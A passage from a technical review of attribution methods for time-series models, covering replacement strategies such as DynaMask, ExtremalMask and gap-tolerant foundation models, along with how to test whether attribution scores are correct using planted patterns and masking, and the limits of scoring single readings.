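Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out, because it needs a realistic distribution of the missing readings for every subset of known ones. The guide to the R package *shapr*, by Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues, describes several ways to estimate these distributions. A user can assume that the readings follow a joint normal distribution, give more weight to training examples that resemble the known readings, or train a neural network to fill any gap. The package also has a method for time series and a function for explaining forecasts. Its developers warn that Kernel SHAP, which assumes that features are independent, may give "a completely wrong answer" when they depend strongly on each other. That is true for a user who wants conditional values, but a user who wants independent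 values would get the wrong answer from the conditional method.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) reports that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose a toolkit fills in missing readings only from recorded windows that match the known readings exactly, and each reading in the explained window has a value that occurs nowhere else. Any single known reading then matches only the explained window, so the estimate equals the full prediction. Whichever reading is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every reading the same score, including those the model ignores.

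### Learning which readings to replace

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduce DynaMask, which looks for a small set of readings that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Each reading of variable $i$ at time $t$ has a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the reading with a replacement:

$$\tilde x_{t,i}=m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

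A mask value of 1 keeps the reading, and a value of 0 replaces it with $\mu_{t,i}$, the variable's average over neighbouring time steps or over only the current and earlier ones. Another version blurs the series around each reading, more strongly where the mask value is lower.

DynaMask leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the mask to keep the prediction close to the original. It also pushes the mask towards keeping a chosen fraction of the readings and hiding the rest. It can penalise jumps in the mask from one time step to the next. The user can search for the smallest fraction that still reproduces the prediction well enough. The final mask values are the scores. In the toy model, keeping the 3 and replacing the 2 with their average of 2.5 leaves the output at 3, so the ideal mask is 1 for the 3 and 0 for the 2.

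Crabbé and van der Schaar tested DynaMask on artificial data in which exactly one of three variables mattered at each time step. DynaMask reached 0.93 on a measure of how well attribution scores separate important from unimportant readings, where 1 is perfect. Integrated gradients reached 0.91, and the other methods reached at most 0.85.

A local average is a poor replacement for a steady reading. If a patient's blood pressure has been high for two days, the average over the neighbouring hours is just as high, so replacing a reading with it changes nothing and the reading looks unimportant even if it matters. Repeating patterns cause the opposite error. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) gives the example of a series with regular spikes and a larger one at the end. A regular spike is probably unimportant, but replacing it with a local average changes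 the series so much that the spike could get a high score. Another regular spike would be a better replacement.

Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, therefore trains a small neural network to produce the replacements together with the mask. In the standard setting, it minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\|m\|_1+\|\mathrm{NN}(x)\|_1+\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big)$$

The first term keeps the mask values low, so that few readings stay in place. The second pulls the replacements $\mathrm{NN}(x)$ towards zero, and the third keeps the prediction close to the original. Without the second term, the network could copy the input and the mask could be zero everywhere, which would suggest that no reading matters. So zero is still the baseline, in the form of a penalty. The formula also doesn't require the replacements to look realistic, so the network may not replace a spike with another spike.

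Enguehard compared the methods on a network that predicts deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The test replaced the 20% of readings with the highest scores by each patient's own averages and measured how far the predictions moved from the originals:

| Method | Change in predictions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| DynaMask | 0.097 |
| ExtremalMask with plain zeros as replacements | 0.116 |
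| ExtremalMask, learned from past and future readings | 0.118 |
| ExtremalMask, learned from past readings only | 0.122 |

About three-quarters of the improvement over DynaMask came without learned replacements. Enguehard attributes this to replacing readings with zero, which in the standardised data was the average over all patients, whereas DynaMask used each patient's own average. Many measurements barely change within 48 hours, so replacing a reading with the patient's own average hides very little. Some of the gap may also come from ExtremalMask dropping DynaMask's requirement to keep a fixed fraction of readings.

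*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) trains the replacements to resemble contrasting examples while staying within the range of the data. This gives them a clearer meaning than replacements that are pulled towards zero.

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, recommend learned masks for intensive care. They applied 14 methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes from 231 variables. Maps from gradient methods and from methods that replace single readings changed sharply between two predictions five minutes apart. The learned masks looked more consistent, but the comparison covers just two patients. Also, a method that penalises jumps will produce smooth maps even when the model's behaviour is not smooth.

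Masks also can't show whether a reading raised or lowered the forecast, as Enguehard acknowledges, and their values don't add up to it.

### Models that accept gaps

Some models can run with inputs missing, so they don't need replacement values. SHAPformer had to be trained specially for this. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, later work from the same group (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026), uses two pretrained models that already accept histories of different lengths and any set of covariates: Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model, and TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for tables to forecasting.

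The task is to forecast hourly electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg for the next 24 hours, with a test year from October 2024 to September 2025. Past demand is split into four groups, and three covariates (holidays, temperature and sunlight) form one group each. These seven groups have 128 subsets, few enough to compute Shapley values exactly.

For both Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, Hertel and colleagues remove the oldest readings by shortening the history, and leave out missing covariates entirely. The two models need different methods for a gap in the middle or at the end of the history. In Chronos-2, they mark the values as missing, and the model internally sets them to zero and adds a marker to distinguish them from real zeros. TabPFN-TS can't handle missing demand values, so they delete those rows. When every group is absent, they use the average demand over roughly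 the past year instead of running the model.

Explaining one forecast took 5.12 seconds with Chronos-2 and 366.84 seconds with TabPFN-TS. Explaining every midnight forecast in a year would take about half an hour with Chronos-2 and 37 hours with TabPFN-TS. With 100 background samples per subset, explaining one forecast would take 12,800 runs of Chronos-2, or about 14 minutes at its normal speed.

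The table shows each group's share of the total absolute scores over the test year.

| Group | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Demand 2 to 7 days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Demand 8 to 28 days ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Older demand | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Holidays | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Sunlight | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The individual scores make sense to people who know the power grid. The holiday variable lowered forecasts for holidays and raised them for the working day after. In cold weather, a drop in temperature raised the forecast, probably because of electric heating. Less sunlight also raised it, since rooftop solar panels then cover less of the demand. The holiday variable, which also marks Sundays, clearly affected TabPFN-TS's Sunday forecasts but had little effect on those of Chronos-2, which apparently gets the weekly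 pattern from past demand.

This is an improvement for users of such models, because the models can handle a history with gaps, unlike one with January night readings in the middle of a July afternoon. But it mostly moves the replacement problem into the pretrained model rather than solving it. If the last day is missing, Chronos-2 has to forecast from the older weeks, using whatever patterns it learned in pretraining. This resembles conditional replacement, except that the user can't inspect the implicit replacement values. The forecast with a gap also may not equal the average forecast over plausible ways of filling that gap.

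The scores can also reflect how poorly a model performs with a short history. TabPFN-TS had an average error of 549 megawatts with one week of past demand, compared with 163 with a full year. In 32 of the 128 subsets, both of the older groups are absent and the model has at most a week of past demand. The large share for older demand may partly reflect the model's poor performance in those cases. Hertel and colleagues suggest a related reason, that a model built for tables needs more history to pick up the patterns of a time series.

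The choice of baseline still affects the scores. Average demand is a flat line, so the scores must account for the whole daily rise and fall, which probably inflates the 87–89% share of past demand. Using a typical day as the baseline would leave less to explain. TabPFN-TS also receives the hour, weekday and month, which are in none of the seven groups, so any effect they have is included in the scores of the other inputs.

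Most networks trained with KnowIt or NeuralForecast expect a complete window, so users still have to choose replacement values. With Chronos-2, one could explain the same forecasts twice using the same seven groups, once with gaps and once with background samples. Comparing the scores would show how much they depend on how the data is removed. At 14 minutes per forecast, a sample of 100 would take about a day.

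## How can anyone tell whether the scores are right?

An explanation can pass the additivity check and still be wrong. If someone shuffles the 672 scores from a correct explanation of a window with 96 time steps and seven variables, the scores still add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, but nearly all of them now belong to the wrong reading.

Published attribution methods can do as badly as a random ranking. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, tested six additive methods from Captum on three types of network and three datasets. In four of the nine combinations, Kernel SHAP was slightly worse than a random ranking at finding the readings that mattered to the network. Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same quantities, was best or tied for best in eight. Sampling error probably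 explains Kernel SHAP's poor results. The method fits a regression to subsets of the readings, and each series in one of the datasets has 3,000 readings. If it uses too few subsets, the scores can be wrong but still have the right total.

A heat map can look convincing without showing what the model used. Turbé and colleagues cite earlier image research in which some methods produced attractive maps that did not depend on the model. A cardiologist who expects a model to use a certain wave in the heartbeat may approve of a map that highlights it, even if the network used something else.

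A proper test can't rely on the scores' total or on an expert's expectations. With artificial data, researchers can decide which readings carry the information and check whether those readings get the high scores. With real data, they can hide the highest-scoring readings and measure how much the model's output changes.

### Planting the answer in artificial data

Ismail and colleagues built the first systematic benchmark of this kind for multivariate time series in 2020. Each of their artificial series has 50 time steps and 50 variables, filled with random values. In most of the datasets, they chose a block of readings and added 1 to each value in it for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. If a network can separate the classes, a good explanation of it should highlight that block.

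The study used ten layouts, in which the block could be large or small, fixed or moving, and could cover only a few time steps or only a few variables. In two layouts, the block's position determined the class. Combining the layouts with seven kinds of random background gave 70 datasets. The study trained four networks (an LSTM, an LSTM with added attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer) and applied ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley value sampling. Shuffled scores served as the control. The main results cover only networks that classified more than 95% of the series correctly.

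Most combinations of network and method failed to find the block reliably. The network affected the results more than the attribution method did. For the LSTM, hiding the highest-scoring readings reduced accuracy about as fast as hiding readings at random. On the fixed central block, three ordinary methods applied to the convolutional network scored between 0.29 and 0.34 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The full-size blocks cover more than 35% of the readings, so these results may be no better than chance.

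In one experiment, Ismail and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into time series in several ways. The heat map for the convolutional network was easy to interpret when the network received a digit as 784 time steps of a single variable, but much harder to interpret when it received the same digit as 28 time steps of 28 variables. The attribution methods seem to have trouble when importance varies across both time and variables. Ismail and colleagues call the mathematical reason an open question.

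### xaitimesynth and its metrics

Researchers have mostly written their own code for planting patterns, which makes results hard to compare. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that plants them in a standard way. The user chooses a background (such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle) and adds a pattern for each class, such as a peak or a pulse. The package records where each pattern is. The user then trains a network on the series with any software, computes attributions, and passes them back to the package, which compares them with the recorded positions.

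The package has eight metrics, and they can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a series has five readings and the pattern is in the second and third:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Part of the pattern | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The next table shows four of the package's metrics for these scores, along with the weighted precision and recall that Ismail and colleagues used. For precision and recall, the "high" scores are the top scores that together make up 80% of the total, here the 5 and the 3.

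| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the highest score is in the pattern | 1 |
| AUC-ROC | How often a reading in the pattern outranks one outside it | 0.83 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of the total score inside the pattern | 0.70 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the top two readings that are in the pattern | 0.50 |
| Weighted precision | Share of the high scores' total that is in the pattern | 0.63 |
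| Weighted recall | Share of the pattern's total score that comes from high scores | 0.71 |

The pointing game is the easiest to pass, because a method has to get only one reading right. It would suit someone who wants to know where to look first. Relevance mass accuracy better suits a user who adds up scores by hour or by variable.

Another of the metrics, AUC-PR, is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Random scores get a higher area when the pattern is longer, so Baer's package can correct for its length:

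$$\text{AUC-PR}'=\frac{\text{AUC-PR}-p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of readings that belong to the pattern. Random scores get about 0 and perfect scores get 1. An area of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the pattern covers 20% of the series and 0.33 if it covers 40%.

### When the network takes another route

Tests with planted data compare the explanation with the pattern planted in the data, but the explanation is supposed to describe the network. The planted pattern is the right answer only if the network uses it to solve the task. Baer considers this likely when the network is accurate and only the pattern separates the classes, but warns that the way the data is made can leave other clues.

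Such clues are easy to create by accident. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) added patterns 60 time steps long to 150-step series of random noise. In half of their datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. They then standardised every series, dividing it by its own standard deviation. A stronger pattern increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the noise more. For a sine wave, this makes the noise outside the pattern about 18% weaker in class 1. A network could classify the series from this difference alone, and a correct explanation of that network would fail the test.

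A network may also need only part of the pattern. If 60 readings are all raised by the same amount, ten of them might be enough, or just the jump at the edge. Baer and colleagues suspect this happened in their datasets with a sudden change of level, where the scores seemed to concentrate on the jump. Scores with low recall could then still describe the network correctly.

Turbé and colleagues make both objections to Ismail and colleagues' benchmark and add that a network can solve it by detecting a raised average, without learning anything about order. Their own artificial data is harder to solve that way. Each series has six variables, two of which contain a short burst of fast oscillation. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than a threshold, so the network has to measure both bursts. Some of the other variables contain square waves as distractions. The network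 could still measure a frequency from only part of a burst, however.

Writing the model by hand removes the doubt about how it works. The test of TSHAP did this with a rule that counts cycles, but such a rule may be much easier to explain than a trained network. Testing with planted data also requires training a new network, so good results support a method and a type of network in general, but do not test the model that a hospital already uses.

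### Hiding the readings with the highest scores

Masking tests work on the user's own model and data. Let $R$ be the readings with the highest scores, for example the top 20%. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(\text{only }R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after hiding the top readings, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after hiding everything else, and it should be small because the top readings should be enough to reproduce the output.

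The toy model outputs the larger of two readings, 3 and 2. With a baseline of 0 and only the top reading in $R$, the results are:

| Reading with the highest score | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| The 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Both measures favour the explanation that ranks the 3 first. However, they use only the ranking, which is the same for integrated gradients (scores of 3 and 0) and Shapley values (2 and 1), so they can't show which scores are right.

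Comprehensiveness can also mislead when readings carry the same information. If both readings were 3, hiding either one would leave the output at 3, so comprehensiveness would be 0 whichever reading the explanation ranked first. Neighbouring readings in a time series often overlap in this way. A small drop in the output can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model can get the same information from another reading.

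### Training the network to expect gaps

A large drop is also ambiguous, because the network may be reacting to an unrealistic window. One earlier remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), also hides the top readings in the training data and trains a new network on what remains. The new network has been trained on windows with gaps, but it may rely on different readings from the original network, which is the one that needed explaining.

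Turbé and colleagues instead prepare the original network for the test by replacing random blocks of each training series with noise. The blocks are up to seven time steps long and together cover up to 80% of the series. When they later hide the highest-scoring readings, they use the same kind of noise, so the network has already seen similar gaps.

The test measures the relative drop in the predicted probability as a growing share of the readings is hidden. Plotting the drop against the share hidden gives a curve, and the area under it is the method's result, with higher being better. The table shows the results for electrocardiograms (ECGs), where the networks had to detect a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The dataset contains 6,877 recordings, 1,857 with the fault.

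| Method | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| GradientShap | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random ranking | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

GradientShap averages gradients at random points between the input and several baselines. These results can help KnowIt users choose among its three methods. Integrated gradients did better than DeepLIFT in all nine combinations of network and dataset, which is evidence against Captum's description of their quality as comparable. The gap was large for the LSTM, perhaps because Captum can't fully apply DeepLIFT to recurrent layers. For the convolutional network, DeepLiftShap did best on the ECGs and came second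 to Shapley value sampling on the other two datasets.

The remedy has to be in place before training starts, so it doesn't help with a network already trained without it. The match is also only approximate, since the gaps in training are random and those in the test follow the attribution scores. Still, the remedy would be fairly easy to add to a modelling library, which already controls training.

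Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the scores are right. If some readings have 40% of the total positive score, hiding them should cause 40% of the drop that comes from hiding all the readings with positive scores. None of the six methods met this standard. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores are better read as a ranking. A reading with a score of 0.1 probably matters more than one with 0.05, but it doesn't necessarily account for 10% of a prediction of 1.

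This standard may be too strict, because even exact Shapley values can fail it. In the toy model, the 3 has two-thirds of the total score, but hiding it causes only one-third of the drop because the 2 takes over. The test relies on readings contributing independently, which they often don't in deep networks. The advice to treat scores as a ranking is still sensible, because most users will read "two-thirds of the score" as "two-thirds of the effect".

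### Good averages and bad explanations

A method can do well on average and fail for a particular patient. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) gives an example with DeepSHAP, another name for DeepLiftShap. On an artificial dataset, hiding the 15% of readings it ranked highest reduced the predicted score by an average of 0.66. In two of the plotted series, the score dropped a lot and the top readings clustered in the wave that decided the class. In two others, the score dropped almost not at all and the top readings were scattered over the whole series.

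Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the average drop, plotting the full distribution of drops, and measuring its shape. A doctor who asks about one patient would then know how often the method fails. They also note that a small drop doesn't always mean a bad explanation. Some series are so far from the boundary between the classes that hiding a few readings can't change the prediction much.

### Positive and negative effects can cancel

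Jang and colleagues, who developed the TIMING method, argue that the usual masking tests are unfair to methods whose scores have a sign. Suppose a model adds up the effects of four readings, which are +5, −4, +2 and +1, so the output is 4. Two methods each choose the two most important readings:

| Readings chosen | Output after hiding both | Net change | Sum of the separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
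| +5 and −4 | 3 | 1 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| +2 and +1 | 1 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The first choice is clearly right, but the second produces a larger net change, because the +5 and the −4 nearly cancel when hidden together. A test based on net change therefore favors methods that pick readings with effects in the same direction.

Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) avoids this by hiding one reading at a time and adding up the sizes of the changes:

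$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\rVert_1$$

Here $F$ is the list of predicted class probabilities and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the input without the $k$ readings whose scores are largest in absolute size. The double bars mean adding up the absolute changes over all classes. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the readings with the smallest scores first. Accurate scores should give a high CPD and a low CPP.

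Their best evidence comes from ranking the same integrated gradients scores in two ways, on a network that predicts deaths in hospital. When they ranked readings by the absolute size of the score and hid the top 10%, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same. When they kept the signs, so that only readings with effects in one direction came first, the figure fell to 85.5%, better than any other method in that comparison. The absolute ranking did better on CPD, at 0.342 against 0.248. Since only the ranking differed, the usual test had mostly measured how the researchers sorted the scores.

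Changing the test also reverses the ranking of methods on the hospital data. In the next table, CPD covers the first 50 readings. The other two columns are in percentage points of probability, measured after masking 20% of the readings. ContraLSP is the mask method that learns its replacements from contrasting examples.

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
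|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.204 | 23.4 | −8.4 |
| DynaMask | 0.052 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 12.7 | −7.1 |

ContraLSP ranks second on comprehensiveness and last on CPD. Jang and colleagues think the mask methods miss readings that work against the prediction. That would be a problem for someone looking for every reading that influenced the diagnosis, but perhaps not for someone who wants the smallest set of readings that supports it.

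CPD also has weaknesses. It adds up every change, including erratic jumps that occur as the window becomes less realistic. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could inflate its result by alternating positive and negative readings. They introduced CPD to treat signed scores fairly, but it doesn't test the signs, so a method that got every sign wrong would have the same CPD as one that got them all right.

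### Tests that work for only one class

Masking tests also work poorly for some predictions, such as a fault detector's prediction that a series is normal. If a fault appears as a spike, hiding the spike turns a faulty series into a normal one, and the prediction changes. But hiding parts of a normal series usually leaves another normal series, so the prediction stays the same and even a perfect explanation of it would do badly on the test.

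*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in four standard datasets, using two types of network and five attribution methods. It measured attribution quality with the degradation score, which is the average gap between two curves of predicted probability, one for removing the least important readings first and one for removing the most important first. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a useless ranking gets about 0.

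On FordA, a dataset of car measurements in which the network has to detect a fault, integrated gradients had an average degradation score of 0.173 for one of the networks. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores as a penalty for inconsistency, which reduced the score to 0.000. The method had therefore scored about 0.35 on one class and zero on the other. The same penalty reduced feature occlusion's score from 0.205 to −0.001.

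Their explanation is that the network has learned to associate the replacement value with one class, as in the fault detector example. The problem appeared with several kinds of replacement, so choosing another value doesn't reliably fix it. A seven-class dataset of electrical devices was less affected, although averaging over many pairs of classes can hide large differences between a few of them.

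The mix of classes can therefore change the result. If 95% of the test series are normal, the average mostly reflects the normal class, for which the test hardly works. Reporting each class separately would reveal this without extra model runs.

### Do the tests agree?

Baer and colleagues used artificial data, so they could run both kinds of test on the same explanations. They used eight datasets, two networks and three attribution methods. When they compared the scores with the planted pattern, the results were better for class 1, which had the stronger or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets. Masking gave better results for class 0 in six. Within each dataset and class, the average correlation between the two tests' results ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A masking test is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has found the pattern, at least in simple data like this.

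Ismail and colleagues' earlier results contain a similar conflict. The table shows both kinds of result for the convolutional network with a fixed central block. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Match with the planted block (higher is better) | Area under the accuracy curve after masking (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLiftShap | 0.344 | 68.3 |
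| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.0 |

The two columns rank the methods in opposite orders. The differences are small, but Ismail and colleagues also found more widely that methods which made accuracy fall fastest usually had the lowest precision and recall. Temporal saliency rescaling, which they added to plain gradients, beat all three methods on both measures, so the tests don't always conflict.

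In Jang and colleagues' test on the artificial Switch-Feature data, ContraLSP was much better than TIMING at finding the important inputs, but TIMING had the higher CPD (0.208 against 0.158). Either result could be used to claim that a method is the best. Because developers choose which tests to emphasise, readers should be cautious when a new method wins mainly on a metric introduced in the same paper.

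Large differences in score are more dependable than small ones. Kernel SHAP came last of the six methods in all nine of Turbé and colleagues' comparisons, which covered three networks and both artificial and real data. It is therefore reasonable to avoid Kernel SHAP, with the settings they used, for long series. The small gap between TIMING and integrated gradients on the hospital data is a much weaker reason to prefer one over the other.

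The tests can disagree and still be useful, because they measure different things. Planted data can show that a method misses information that was almost certainly important, while masking shows whether this particular model responds to the readings the method ranked highest. There is little reason to use a method that fails both. When the results conflict, the user should first check whether the network found a shortcut, whether several readings carry the same information, and whether the result depends on the class.

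Nearly all this evidence comes from classification. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) proposed two measures for forecasting models because little work had been done on evaluating local explanations for time series. The WinTSR paper has since reported masking tests on electricity and traffic forecasts. A forecast has no classes to compare, but one with 24 horizons needs a separate test for each horizon, because opposite effects could cancel if the horizons were combined.

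### Which toolkits include a test?

Baer compares the packages that compute or evaluate attributions. The table below covers those most relevant to time series.

| Package | Computes attributions | Tests by changing the input | Compares scores with known positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Yes | Yes | No |
| time_interpret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TSInterpret | Yes | No | No |
| Quantus | No | Yes | Yes |
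| xaitimesynth | No | No | Yes |

Captum's two tests are infidelity and sensitivity. Infidelity measures how much the output change caused by a random change to the input differs from the change the scores predict. Sensitivity measures how much the scores themselves change when the input changes slightly. Scores that don't depend on the model could be perfectly stable, so low sensitivity alone is little evidence that the scores are right. Quantus has the widest choice of metrics but is mainly for images. In 2022, Höllig and colleagues planned to add metrics to TSInterpret, but Baer's comparison still lists none for it.

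The modelling libraries offer less help with checking scores. KnowIt's planned testbench isn't available yet, NeuralForecast's tutorial checks only additivity, and Unit8's SHAP example for Darts includes no test. Users of KnowIt or NeuralForecast could still extract the network and run Captum's tests on it.

A user can run a simple masking test without extracting anything. The user replaces the top-scored readings in the original series, generates a new forecast with the library, and repeats this with the same number of randomly chosen readings. If replacing the random readings changes the forecast just as much, the scores have failed the test. Scaling can distort the result. When a library scales each window by its own median, replacing a few readings can shift the median and so change every other input. The test would then measure the effect of the new scaling along with that of the replaced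 readings.

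## What can correct scores still fail to tell the user?

Even a perfect attribution method would only divide one output of one model among readings at particular time steps. People often look at a heat map to find out something else, such as what pattern the model detects, how a machine works, or what would happen if a reading changed.

### Patterns that no single reading contains

A network that detects faults in engine vibrations may respond to the signal's frequency. A single reading has no frequency, so a method that scores individual readings has to divide the credit among many of them.

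Two tiny models show the effect. Model A measures how strongly a series flips up and down from one step to the next, and model B measures its average level:

$$A(x)=\left(\frac{x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4}{4}\right)^2\qquad B(x)=\left(\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{4}\right)^2$$

Suppose model A detects rapid oscillation and model B detects a high average. A receives the series 1, −1, 1, −1, and B receives 1, 1, 1, 1. Both models output 1, and with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give every reading a score of 0.25. These scores are correct, but the two heat maps are identical, so the user can't tell from them which pattern each model detects.

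*What about the Latent Space?* (*Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*, 2023) tested this problem in ten experiments on artificial series made of sine waves and noise. In four experiments, the class depended on a short distinctive shape that covered a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depended on the main wave's frequency, amplitude or phase (where in its cycle the wave starts). The study trained six networks and explained them with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for inputs similar to the one being explained. The table shows the accuracy of four of the networks.

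| Network | Short shape | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85% | 97% | 52% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 62% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 74% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| LSTM with attention to its inputs | 93% | 94% | 95% | 100% |

The heat maps were hard to interpret when the class depended on a wave property. Apart from the plain LSTM on phase, the networks learned the wave properties well and were usually more accurate on them than on the short shapes, so poor training can't explain the difficulty.

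The study recommends comparing several attribution methods first. If their maps highlight one segment, the network probably relies on a local shape. If the maps make no sense, it may help to look at a counterfactual, which is a similar series from the other class. In the experiments on amplitude and phase, counterfactuals correctly showed the higher peak or the shifted wave. Users who suspect that frequency matters can extract the frequencies before training, so that the network takes frequencies as input and the scores apply to them.

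### Integrated gradients for frequencies

An earlier workshop paper on the same problem, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, suggested that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT might work if redesigned. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) redesigns integrated gradients to score frequencies instead of time steps.

The calculation relies on the fact that any series is a sum of waves. Let $u_k(t)$ be the value of wave $k$ at time $t$, and let $c_k$ be the strength of that wave in the input and $c'_k$ its strength in the baseline. With real-valued waves, the score of wave $k$ is

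$$s_k=(c_k-c'_k)\sum_t u_k(t)\,\bar g_t$$

Here $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient for the reading at time $t$ along the path from the baseline to the input. Ordinary integrated gradients already computes these averages, so the new scores need no extra model runs. The new scores are also still additive. For model A, the wave that flips at every step gets the full score of 1 and all other waves get 0.

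*Time series saliency maps* demonstrates the method on a network that separates waves of two frequencies. The ordinary heat map was hard to interpret, but the frequency map for the first class showed that only the 1 Hz component contributed. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) also raises the difficulty of choosing a baseline. The choice is easier with frequencies, because a strength of zero means the wave is absent.

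Frequency maps have the opposite weakness. A single spike contains every frequency, so the credit for it spreads over the whole map, and the map doesn't show when the spike occurred. Users can compute both maps from the same gradients and see which is more concentrated.

### Scoring trend and scale with C-SHAP

A trend is also hard to see in scores for single readings. If a pressure falls slowly over 100 time steps, each reading contributes a little to the trend and none stands out. *C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes Shapley values for patterns, which it calls concepts. An older framework, *timeXplain* (2020), offered explanations in terms of frequencies and summary statistics, but C-SHAP can combine several kinds of pattern in one explanation.

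Jutte and colleagues split each series into six concepts:

$$y=\text{trend}+\text{bias}+\text{scale}\times(\text{low}+\text{variance}\times\text{high})$$

The trend is a straight line through the data, the bias is the average level, and the scale is the largest swing that remains. "Low" and "high" are the slow and fast fluctuations, and the variance describes how the size of the fast ones changes over time. The calculation then works as follows:

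1. Split the window to be explained, and 100 windows from the training data, into the six concepts.
2. Choose a subset of concepts to keep, and take the others from a training window.
3. Put the six concepts back together as a series and run the model on it.
4. Repeat for all 100 training windows and average the outputs.
5. Do this for all 64 subsets and calculate the exact Shapley values.

This takes at most 6,400 model runs, however long the series is. The network doesn't have to change, as long as the concepts can be recombined into the original series.

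Jutte and colleagues tested C-SHAP on a network that uses 100 pressure readings to estimate how many more cycles a simulated aircraft engine will last. In their example, C-SHAP clearly showed that the trend was important, while Kernel SHAP spread the importance across the individual readings. Another network used a motion sensor above the right knee to tell whether a person was standing, walking, sitting or lying down. This network relied mainly on bias (the average level) and scale (the size of the swings), which makes sense because the average level reflects the angle of the knee and walking produces the largest swings.

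However, the result depends on the choice of concepts. For one of the motion recordings, scale ranked first under the six-part split. When the same network and recording were analyzed with a standard wavelet decomposition, which has no separate part for scale, the slow-moving part of the signal ranked first. C-SHAP can credit only the concepts on its list, so it would explain a network that measures the gap between two spikes in terms of trend, scale and so on. Jutte and colleagues also chose several settings by eye and have not yet tested whether users understand the explanations better.

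### Two sensors with the same information

Suppose two sensors, A and B, measure a machine's temperature and nearly always agree. Three networks forecast its temperature an hour ahead with equal accuracy. Both sensors read 18 °C, and the baseline for each is 14 °C.

| Network's forecast | Score of sensor A | Score of sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| The reading of A | 4 | 0 |
| The reading of B | 0 | 4 |
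| The average of A and B | 2 | 2 |

Every score is correct for its network, but someone who trains only one network will conclude that A matters, that B matters, or that both do, depending on chance in training. The same can happen with two neighbouring lags of one sensor.

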